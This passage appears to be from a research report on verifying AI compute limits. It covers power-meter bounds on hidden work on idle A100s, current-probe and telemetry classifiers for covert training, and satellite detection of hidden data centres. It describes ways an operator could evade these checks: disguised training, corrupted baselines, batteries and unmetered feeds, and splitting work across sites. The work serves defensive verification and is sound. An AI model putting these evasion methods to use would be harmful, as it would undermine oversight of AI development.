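where r_D and r_H are the costs of a declared and a hidden operation and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier has no reason for alarm while the total is low enough to be honest. The highest honest total is the declared work at its most expensive plus the overhead at its highest. A cheating operator gains the most room if the declared work and the overhead actually cost as little as possible and the hidden work is cheap too. Rearranging gives the energy limit:

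H ≤ [(highest r_D − lowest r_D) × D + (highest E₀ − lowest E₀)] ÷ lowest r_H

The first part of the numerator is uncertainty about the declared work, and the second is uncertainty about the overhead. Any energy within this uncertainty could have powered hidden operations.

The second limit is capacity, since hidden work can only use the time that declared work leaves free. Suppose the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity. The hidden work can use the remaining 1 − h, possibly in a number format that runs γ times as fast:

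H ≤ (1 − h) × γ × M

M is the number of operations the chip could perform at peak speed in the declared format over the whole period. Kimpson and colleagues use it as their unit, so a result of 0.5 "machines" means hidden work equal to half the chip's peak output. The final bound is whichever limit is smaller.

Hidden work is limited by the chip's spare time and by how much extra energy use could go undetected. As declared work increases, the chip has less spare time, but the energy its declared work should use becomes more uncertain, so more hidden work could go undetected. The worst case for the verifier is an intermediate load, where the two limits are equal.

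### What the A100 measurements show

To find the range of the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 power readings of an A100 doing no declared work. For each reading, the card was in one of five states, from cold with no program attached to hot right after heavy computation. The readings ran from 62.9 W to 96.2 W. Allowing for a meter error of ±5% extends the range to 59.8–101.0 W, a width of 41.2 W.

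The main calculation assumes that the declared work runs in a 16-bit format, which the verifier has confirmed, and costs between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. The hidden work runs in an 8-bit format at twice the peak speed and adds at least 0.51 pJ per operation. The worst case then comes when declared work uses 42% of the chip:

Energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16 machines

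Capacity limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16 machines

The overhead contributes the 0.26 in the first line. The result can exceed one machine because it is measured in 16-bit capacity, while the hidden operations are 8-bit and run faster. In this case, the power reading cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's entire normal output.

This is a ceiling that a real operator might not be able to reach, since it requires combining the lowest overhead with the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues also built cheating runs to test how much work they could hide. Each run completed its declared work and some hidden work while using about as much energy as an honest run. The energy test accepted these runs with 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 machines of hidden work, depending on the amount of declared work. The worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

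The verifier can lower the ceiling by learning more about the declared work or by justifying assumptions about the hidden work. The restrictions in the table are cumulative.

| Restriction added | Ceiling, in machines |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It reruns the declared work on its own hardware, knowing the operator's clock speed and where the data was held | 0.34 |
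| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two pieces of a real language model that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip has a program loaded throughout, which rules out the lowest overhead readings | 0.059 |

The figure of 0.059 would make power metering fairly strict, but it depends on all four restrictions. No method for observing the clock speed from outside is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also holds only if the verifier's and operator's hardware differ by no more than about 0.05 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2–3% between A100s of the same version but did not test other models.

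The third restriction makes the largest proportional difference and is plausible. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran transformer blocks, the repeating units of a language model, on real text, the added energy was at least 2.53 pJ per operation. They caution that this result covers only two configurations and does not prove that all useful work takes as much energy.

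All these numbers are for one chip model, the A100, and come from its own energy counter, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure. An outside meter would also record power conversion and cooling, which would widen the range of possible overhead. There is no equivalent bound for a facility, because an operator with many chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave that problem open.

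### Applying the bound to retired chips

The calculations in this part are arithmetic based on the A100 measurements, not results from an experiment. A chip declared idle has no declared work, so D and h are both zero. Uncertainty about the declared work disappears, and only the 41.2 W of uncertainty about the overhead remains. Measured against the A100's 16-bit peak speed, the amount of hidden work that the reading cannot exclude at the lowest cost of 0.51 pJ is:

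41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26 machines

At the 2.53 pJ measured for transformer blocks, the same calculation gives:

41.2 W ÷ (2.53 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 ÷ 789 ≈ 0.05 machines

Both results are well below 1.16, because an operator that declares a chip idle can't hide secret work behind declared work. The verifier also doesn't need to rerun declared work, which takes much of its effort at a busy site. Detection depends on how precisely the verifier knows the idle draw.

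Five per cent of one chip sounds harmless, but retired chips may sit together in large numbers. Consider a site with 1,000 A100s, all declared idle. Using the same range for every chip, the verifier would have to accept any total between 59.8 and 101.0 kW. Now suppose that 100 of the chips are running at 400 W each and the other 900 are idling at the lowest level:

100 × 400 W + 900 × 59.8 W = 40.0 kW + 53.8 kW = 93.8 kW

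This is inside the accepted range, and up to 121 chips could be running without pushing the total above it. Random differences between 1,000 chips would mostly average out, but the operator can put them all into the same idle state, so it seems right to use the whole range.

At 40% utilisation, 121 A100s would perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, enough to exceed the limit on further training in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. One hundred A100s could instead run 50 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model.

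The 0.05 figure gives nearly the same total. If each of the 1,000 chips did 0.05 machines' worth of hidden work for 90 days, together they would complete about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. The estimates agree because 400 W at 40% utilisation is about 2.7 pJ per operation above the idle level, close to the energy measured for transformer blocks.

This example favors the operator in at least two ways. First, it works only if the other 900 chips are in their lowest state. If they all had programs loaded, they would draw at least 73.4 W each by the raw readings, and the total would be about 106 kW, which is too high. Second, the top of the accepted range is questionable for retired hardware that has supposedly done nothing for a month, because the 96.2 W reading came from a chip that had just finished heavy work. That chip's draw fell to 76.5 W over the next four readings.

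However, the second A100 that Vadari tested drew about 105 W with a session open, which is above the range. A verifier that lowered the ceiling for every chip could accuse honest operators whose hardware normally draws more power. To lower it safely, the verifier would need a baseline for each chip.

### Narrowing the definition of idle

The verifier can reduce the uncertainty by allowing only one idle state. For example, an agreement could require that retired chips be powered on with no program attached. If such a chip normally drew 62.9 W and a meter error of 5% were the only remaining uncertainty, the range would be about 6.3 W wide instead of 41.2 W. The work that the meter could not rule out would fall to 0.04 machines per chip at the lowest energy per operation, and to less than 0.01 at the energy per operation of transformer blocks. At the site with 1,000 chips, at most 18 chips running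 at 400 W could go undetected within the margin.

A second advantage of this rule is that a server-level meter should be able to detect when a program starts using an Nvidia chip, if the rest of the server's power draw is steady. The program has to open a session first, and Vadari found that this alone added about 26 W on an A100 and 50 W on an H100. It is unclear how reliable this signal would be if an operator tried to suppress it. Vadari used the default power settings and notes that nobody has studied whether a low power cap would affect this increase.

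Metering each server also makes it harder to concentrate work in a few chips. By the measured range, eight idle A100s should draw between 478 and 808 W. If one chip ran at 400 W and the other seven stayed at their lowest level, the server would draw 819 W, just above that range. The operator could still spread hidden work thinly across the site, since the energy allowance per chip would be the same. However, a job divided among 1,000 chips has to move much more data between them, and each chip would run only in short bursts. A meter that takes frequent readings might detect those bursts even if the average stayed within the range.

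### Why off is easier to verify than idle

A chip that is fully off should draw no power, and a chip without power cannot compute. The verifier therefore does not need to know the energy used per operation, the number format or the state of the software. Any draw above the meter's error and the known auxiliary load (equipment the operator is allowed to keep running) is a breach.

"Off" has to mean that no electricity reaches the server. A server shut down through software usually still powers a small management controller, which lets staff restart it remotely. Across 125 servers, these controllers would add to the auxiliary load and make it less certain. Opening the circuit breaker removes that load and prevents anyone from restarting the chips with a command over the network.

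The table compares the room for hidden work at the example site under each rule. The last row assumes the verifier knows the auxiliary load, such as lights, cameras and network equipment, to within 1 kW.

| Declared condition of 1,000 A100s | Unexplained power | Chips at 400 W that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Idle in any state | 41.2 kW | 121 |
| Idle with no program attached | 6.3 kW | 18 |
| Fully off | 1 kW | 2 |

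Even the two chips in the last row would probably exceed the margin, because the server around them would also need power for its processors and fans. A server running all eight A100s at 400 W each would draw at least 3.2 kW, more than three times the margin. The comparison depends on keeping the auxiliary load small and stable. If the same meter also covered a busy office or the cooling for a neighbouring data hall, normal variation could hide a working server. The verifier would do better to put the retired racks on their own circuit. It would also need a meter that is accurate at low loads, since one chosen for the site's full consumption may be imprecise near zero.

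Switching the chips off would also save the operator money. A thousand idle A100s use between 129 and 218 MWh in 90 days by the measured range, not counting the rest of the servers. The main drawback is a slower return to service, which an operator that keeps the chips as spares may have honest reasons to avoid. That reason is weak for hardware the operator says it has retired for good, so a refusal to cut the power would deserve an explanation.

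An idle chip provides better evidence than a switched-off one in one respect, because its power draw shows that something is still connected, although any other device that used as much power would produce the same reading. A meter reads zero for both a rack of switched-off chips and an empty rack, so an operator could remove the chips and run them somewhere else without changing the reading. A verifier that relies on chips being off therefore has to check separately that they are still there.

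If chips are declared to be in storage, unexpected electricity use at the warehouse is a useful warning, but normal use does not prove that all the chips are still there. For chips nobody has accounted for, there is no meter to check, so investigators have to begin with indirect evidence such as utility records.

### Electricity that does not pass through the meter

All of these comparisons depend on the meter covering every source of electricity available to the chips. A data centre may have more than one grid connection, and it usually has backup generators and batteries. Some sites also generate their own electricity all the time. A meter on the main grid connection does not record electricity that enters the site's wiring beyond that point.

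The simplest case is an unmetered feed, such as a second grid connection, a cable from a neighbouring building or a circuit from another tenant's part of the same site. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the metered consumption with the cooling equipment, the electrical installation and the heat leaving the building. The operator of a site declared off would have to explain why it still needs its chillers.

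A generator needs its own meter on its output. Running 100 A100s at 400 W for 90 days takes 86.4 MWh, not counting the rest of the servers, so a diesel generator would need regular fuel deliveries, which inspectors could check against its declared use. Honest operators also run their generators briefly for tests, which would appear in the log as short, scheduled runs.

Batteries store electricity without producing any. A battery behind the site meter can supply the chips for some hours while the meter shows nothing unusual, but the operator has to recharge it afterwards. Over several weeks, the meter still records all the energy the battery delivered, plus the losses from charging it. The verifier mainly has to check how much charge the battery held at the start and make sure that nobody brings in charged batteries from elsewhere.

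Batteries are a bigger problem for reading short-term patterns. In their paper on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues point out that energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the changes in power draw that reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Such storage may have an innocent purpose, since rapid swings in power are a problem for the electricity grid. They suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, where charging and discharging would follow the rhythm of the hidden work. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to be closer to the chips as well. Their study used simulated power readings and did not model storage large enough to flatten the load completely, so nobody has yet shown how well a second meter would work in a real building.

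Rack meters avoid many of these problems because electricity from the grid, a generator or a central battery has to pass through them to reach the chips, but they do not cover a server that somebody has moved to another circuit. A verifier with both rack and site meters could check one against the other. The electricity entering from the grid and generators, adjusted for any change in battery charge, should equal the consumption of the racks, cooling and other equipment plus a predictable loss. A persistent difference would mean that a meter was faulty or that electricity was flowing along a route the verifier had not recorded.

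Baker and colleagues propose protecting the meters with enclosures that reveal tampering and cameras that watch them. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do, and the operator could examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions. The logs from a site declared off should contain little worth hiding, so an operator may be more willing to accept meters there than at a working data centre.

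Physical inspections can also make up for weaknesses in the instruments, and Scher and Thiergart argue that they can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. At an idle site, an inspector could cut the power to one rack at a time and measure how far the site's total power draw falls. Cutting power to a rack of idle A100 servers should cause a small, predictable drop. A much larger drop would show that the chips in the rack had been working.

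## Recognising the type of work from electrical current

A meter that totals electricity use can only give an upper limit on the hidden work a chip might have done, and on an A100 that limit is loose. A fast recording of the current contains more information, because current rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the job. In 2026, researchers tested how well a verifier could recognise hidden training from such patterns. Some clamped a probe around a chip's power cable, and others used telemetry, the data a chip reports about itself.

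### Why the patterns differ

Training repeats a cycle of three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of data. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. In the optimiser update, it changes the parameters. Inference has only forward passes.

The optimiser update is the easiest phase of training to recognise. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy, so the current stays high. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, and the current falls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this produces a brief, deep dip in power at every training step. In one of their set-ups, a step on a model with 14 billion parameters took 1.24 seconds.

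Inference has its own power pattern. Scher and Thiergart explain that a language model first reads the prompt (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill is heavy on arithmetic and draws more power than decoding, which is limited by memory speed. Prefill therefore resembles training more closely than decoding does. An idle chip draws little current, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the variation in that current was high-frequency noise.

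Training also takes more energy for each piece of text than running the model does. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass needs about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times the computation of running the model on it. They argue that an operator can shift this energy use in time, or train less, but cannot avoid it. The argument is of limited help at a busy site, because a meter measures energy per second and the verifier may not know how much text the chip processed.

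### Classifiers and baseline checks

A verifier can use these patterns in two ways. One is to train a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. The verifier records its own chips running training, inference and other work, including training disguised in every way it can think of. It trains the classifier on these recordings, then applies it to recordings from the operator's chips. This works only if the operator's chips behave like the verifier's and the operator has not found a disguise the verifier didn't anticipate.

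As an alternative, Scher and Thiergart propose a baseline check, in which inspectors with temporary access to the code watch the operator run its permitted work and record the chip's activity. The verifier then flags any later activity that departs from those recordings. Inspectors need to see the code again only if the readings change or the operator introduces new work. Baker and colleagues also want to compare a chip's physical signature with the one its declared work should produce, but they would do the analysis on the verifier's own secured chips.

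A baseline check needs no examples of forbidden work, but the verifier must record every kind of permitted work beforehand. To evade the check, hidden training must look like permitted work, which is harder than looking unlike training.

### How well classifiers recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier from nine telemetry readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, collected once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop card to the B200, including both memory sizes of the A100. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees for each recording. It was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training.

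The classifier was accurate on unfamiliar hardware as long as its examples came from a variety of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the examples and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. However, a classifier that had learned from a single gaming card often misclassified more than half of the recordings from data-centre chips. False alarms could also be a problem at a large site. The classifier labelled 3.06% of non-training recordings as training, so if 1,000 chips were running the same mix of permitted work, it would flag about 30 of them at any one time.

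Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe to take ten million readings a second from a single H200. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, cover 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. A random forest sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The inference recordings contained only prefill, which made the test demanding but left decoding untested.

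Disguised training is harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. They tested each family on a classifier trained on the other families but not on that one. On average it detected 92.2% of the disguised training, but only 42.6% in the hardest family, which came from a round in which the evaders could examine the previous classifier. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every case. The method is therefore weakest against new disguises, and a verifier cannot know which ones an operator has invented.

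Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 further recordings with four disguises. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained without examples of that disguise still caught at least 99% of cases. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88% (95% confidence interval), because the optimiser update took up so little of those recordings that it barely affected the averages the classifier used.

They therefore added a rule that looks for the dip directly:

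dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current)

A steady current gives a depth near 0, and a fall to one-third of the median gives 0.67. The disguised recordings typically reached about 0.68. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 in this test) and the dip consists mainly of low frequencies. The frequency condition is meant to exclude moments when the chip is idle. With this rule, detection rose to at least 98%. However, Gargiulo and Kulp devised it in response to this disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one.

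Disguises also slow training down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, training speed fell by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. An operator would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time, which matters if their stock of old chips is limited.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed that a classifier can transfer badly between two similar set-ups. He built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own recordings of an H200. Both studies used the same chip model and type of probe, but they sampled and filtered the signal differently. The classifier built with disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled all permitted prefill as training. The one built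 without them mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of the three runs completely. A verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

### Who controls the readings

Telemetry reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent the readings, or replay a recording of permitted work while the chip does something else. A better classifier would not help, because its input would be false.

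Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on trustworthy telemetry. The readings would have to come from a source that the operator cannot alter, be signed with a key in the hardware, and be protected against replay. The verifier would also need proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant circuits and firmware this requires do not yet exist. Chips that have already been retired therefore lack them.

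Telemetry is better evidence when the suspect does not control the machine. A cloud company can read it at a level its tenants cannot reach, and an employer can do the same with an employee who has only ordinary user access. An honest owner worried about private jobs on idle racks could therefore start with telemetry, which costs nothing extra to collect. It would protect much less against an intruder who had taken over the whole machine.

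A probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around the power cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current. The operator's software can change the reading only by changing the work. However, the verifier needs physical access to each chip, protection against tampering and probably a continuing presence on site. The electronics need not be exceptional, since accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about ten million to 38,000 readings a second.

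The probe detects changes in current but not a steady level, and it misses any power the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board. A verifier would therefore also need an ordinary power meter.

An outside meter can add information even when the chip's telemetry is accurate, because the telemetry does not include the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a cheap wall meter and compared its readings with the chip's own for 49 kinds of work. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 W when some disguises made the main processor work hard.

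### Testing a baseline check

As far as Kimpson could find, his main experiment was the first published test of a baseline check with an outside sensor. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, spread over several days. The permitted work was idling, and prefill and decoding with a small, 168-million-parameter language model.

His detector, an isolation forest, learns only from permitted work. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one from the rest. A recording unlike the others takes fewer splits to separate and gets a high score. Kimpson trained the detector on one set of permitted recordings and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a second such set would exceed it. The detector scores a five-second stretch of current every second, and an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold.

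On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, inside permitted inference. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor caught the other 188. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It occurred during idling, which made up 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 29 minutes of decoding, but that test was too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour.

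Kimpson also tried five disguises, and the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. These rates are not directly comparable with the 43% and 48–88% from the other studies, because his recordings did not include the kind of disguise that caused those low results.

An alarm from this detector means only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work all received similar scores, and the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. The classifier Kimpson ran for comparison raised no alarm on the same work.

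### When the baseline is incomplete or corrupt

The reliability of a baseline check depends on the quality of its recordings. Kimpson deliberately introduced several kinds of fault into his recordings and found that some were obvious but others could not be detected.

| Fault in the baseline | Effect on hidden training | Effect on permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
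| Both sets contain only decoding | All training that shared the chip with inference flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Teaching set contains only decoding; threshold set also contains idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold set | One hidden run missed completely | Fewer recordings flagged than before |
| Training makes up about 7% of the teaching set | A run of ordinary full-model training missed completely | No increase in flagged recordings |

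The monitor in the second row is useless, but its constant alarms would at least alert the verifier to a problem. The failure in the third row is more dangerous. Because the detector was built without examples of idling, it gave idle recordings very high scores. These raised the threshold so far that training scored below it and went undetected. An inspector could cause this failure by forgetting to include one kind of permitted work, even if the operator did not cheat.

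The last two rows show what an operator could gain by training while inspectors believe they are recording permitted work. The monitor raises no alarm in either case, so a lack of alarms does not prove that it works.

Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. This would expose the fault in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the fault in the fourth row, where the monitor missed the hidden run despite flagging more than 99% of ordinary training. The test work therefore has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about, so the verifier needs some examples of forbidden work after all, though only for testing.

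Recordings also go out of date. Kimpson made one baseline from about four minutes of decoding on a single day. It flagged 29% of decoding from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. His full baseline, which covered several days, was much more stable.

### When idle is the only permitted state

Chips declared idle are the simplest case for a baseline check. The verifier only has to record what idling looks like and treat any other activity as suspect, including inference, so it does not have to distinguish hidden training from busy, varied inference. A classifier that looks only for training would make a poor first alarm because it is meant to ignore inference, the job old chips are best suited to. It could help investigators decide afterwards which rule the operator may have broken.

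A corrupt baseline is also easier to prevent. Inspectors could cut the power, restart the chip with no program attached and the network disconnected, and then record it. If the operator ran a job during the recording, an ordinary power meter would probably reveal it, because a working A100 can draw 400 W and an idle one draws about 100 W at most. The baseline would still have to include any permitted housekeeping, such as health checks and firmware updates. Leaving these out of both sets of recordings would cause false alarms rather than missed work.

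However, idle recordings can vary from day to day. Kimpson's threshold flagged 0.1% of them on one day and 9% on the next. This may be partly because his equipment had no filter to keep out very high frequencies. He calculates that when the chip was idle, noise from those frequencies could have been up to 13 times as strong as the signal he wanted to measure. Anyone verifying that chips are idle should use such a filter and record the baseline over several days.

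False alarms would also add up. At one alarm per chip every 8.35 hours, 1,000 idle chips would produce about 2,900 alarms a day. But a large training run takes weeks, so the verifier of a retired site rarely needs an answer within three seconds. It could count the minutes each chip spends in alarm and investigate only the chips with the highest totals. In Kimpson's test, an idle chip was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of the time, or under two minutes a day, so a chip that was in alarm for an hour would stand out. No study has tested such a rule.

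A probe might also detect hidden work spread too thinly over many supposedly idle chips for a power meter to detect, since Kimpson's monitor caught bursts of about five seconds even against a background of inference. The power meter complements the probe by measuring the size of the current, which both probe studies deliberately ignored in favour of its shape. Size is strong evidence in itself when a chip is supposed to be idle.

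Chips that are supposed to be fully off don't need this analysis, because any current at all is a breach. The method doesn't work for chips that are in storage or unaccounted for, because there is no live cable to clamp a probe onto.

### What remains untested

Nobody has published a test of an idle-only baseline on retired chips. Both probe studies used an H200 from the same provider, Amodo Design. The evidence on the A100 comes from Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry, and their results cover only Nvidia chips released since 2020. It is unknown whether years of wear, a repair or a replacement power circuit would change a chip's pattern. The pattern may also be faint on older models. In their paper on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues report that the training cycle on one A100 changed its power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, although this measurement came from the chip's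 own counter, which may have smoothed out brief dips.

Evidence on large clusters is even more limited. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips in one server and found that training across several chips was easier to detect, because the traffic between them is distinctive. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several chips, so a site with 1,000 chips might need 1,000 probes.

A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, roughly once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Scher and Thiergart cite swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector using at least two meter readings a second identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes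 of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small real experiment, that disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. The simulated training run dominated the building's power consumption, so the simulations provide little evidence about detecting a few reactivated servers among many busy ones.

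The least certain question is how these detectors would perform against an operator who studies them and adapts. Kimpson did not test this. Rahman and Tajdari came closest, in a round where evaders could examine the classifier and up to 94% of the disguised training escaped it. After retraining, the classifier caught 43–87% of the disguises it had not yet seen. The evaders used only standard AI software, but a state could write its own low-level code. At a site declared idle, an operator would have to disguise computation as idleness rather than as inference. This seems considerably harder because even light work changes a chip's current, but no study has yet tried it.

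## Finding unregistered sites from electricity, heat and satellite images

A verifier can use meters and current probes only at sites it knows about. To find an unregistered site, it has to rely mainly on signs of energy use that can be detected from outside. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a working site needs a power supply and a way to remove the heat. Investigators can look for evidence of the power supply in utility records, warm surfaces in infrared images, and cooling equipment in ordinary overhead photographs.

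### Whose cooperation each method needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images and energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the suspected country's consent. Energy monitoring here means obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten assume instead that the utility has to cooperate, which makes the method much weaker against a hostile state. A government searching its own territory does not have this problem if its law lets it demand the utility's records.

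| Method | What it can reveal | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Utility records | A high, steady load by day and night | The electricity company, and usually the host government |
| Ordinary satellite images | Cooling towers, chillers, substations, generators | None |
| Thermal satellite images | Warm roofs and cooling equipment | None |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Permission to fly over the area |
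| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Access to land near the site |

Utility records can reveal a data centre because its electricity use hardly changes, whereas most commercial buildings use much more at some hours than at others.

Satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission, but covering a whole country is expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing a country the size of Malaysia (about 330,000 square kilometres) once would cost about $5 million.

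### How detectability changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten assess sites of different sizes, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table gives their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide. For the largest size, the power figure is calculated at the same rate and the cooling is inferred from the next size down.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Detectability |
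|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six small units with outdoor condensers | No distinctive sign from outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Poor, because many ordinary buildings have the same equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Larger groups of the same equipment | Detectable, and difficult to conceal |

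The change between 1,000 and 10,000 occurs because cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, make financial sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A computing site of that size can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of tall towers would look odd because small buildings rarely need so much cooling. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

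The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site does not look unusual, because air-cooled chillers are long metal boxes that also serve hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and utility records as only partly effective at finding concealed sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at finding those of 10,000. They cannot rule out hidden sites anywhere in that range, although they stress that the effect of concealment is very uncertain.

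Old chips are easier to find than newer ones with the same total computing capacity because they draw more power, and the difference is growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, or about 1.2 kW each, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. A search based on power will therefore miss more and more capacity at hidden sites that use new chips, but not at sites that use A100s, because the efficiency of those chips is fixed.

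Even so, the strictest proposed rules cannot be enforced by searching from outside. The 1,030 A100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days draw about 1 MW, a level at which detection is poor. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and draws about 16 kW, roughly one six-hundredth of the power of the smallest sites that satellites can find reliably.

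An operator could also divide a large job among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and a load of about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, and suggest that a 30% increase in the cost of training would not deter it. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

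### One classifier and four missed sites

Much of the evidence for the 10 MW line comes from one test of Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

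Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the number of large sites or the false alarm rate, and a search of a whole country would depend heavily on the false alarm rate.

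They acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but a better classifier might find smaller ones. The change in cooling equipment gives some independent reason to expect that sites below 10 MW are harder to detect, though it does not imply a sharp cut-off.

### What photographs from orbit can show

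The Federation of American Scientists describes how to recognise a very large data centre in satellite images. The main hall is usually the biggest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. A substation is an open concrete lot with thin steel frames and box-shaped transformers. Backup generators look like rows of narrow containers without fans. Cooling towers have large round fans, which are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers are visible only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimetres. A similar building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse.

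These guidelines come from sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and they have many exceptions. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, substations in hot countries may be too, and some Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. They work much better for following construction at a known address.

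Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units and adding up a typical capacity for each. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, this method gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. But the method estimates only how much heat the equipment could remove, because a photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning. A retired data centre with its chillers still on the roof therefore looks much the same whether or not its servers are running.

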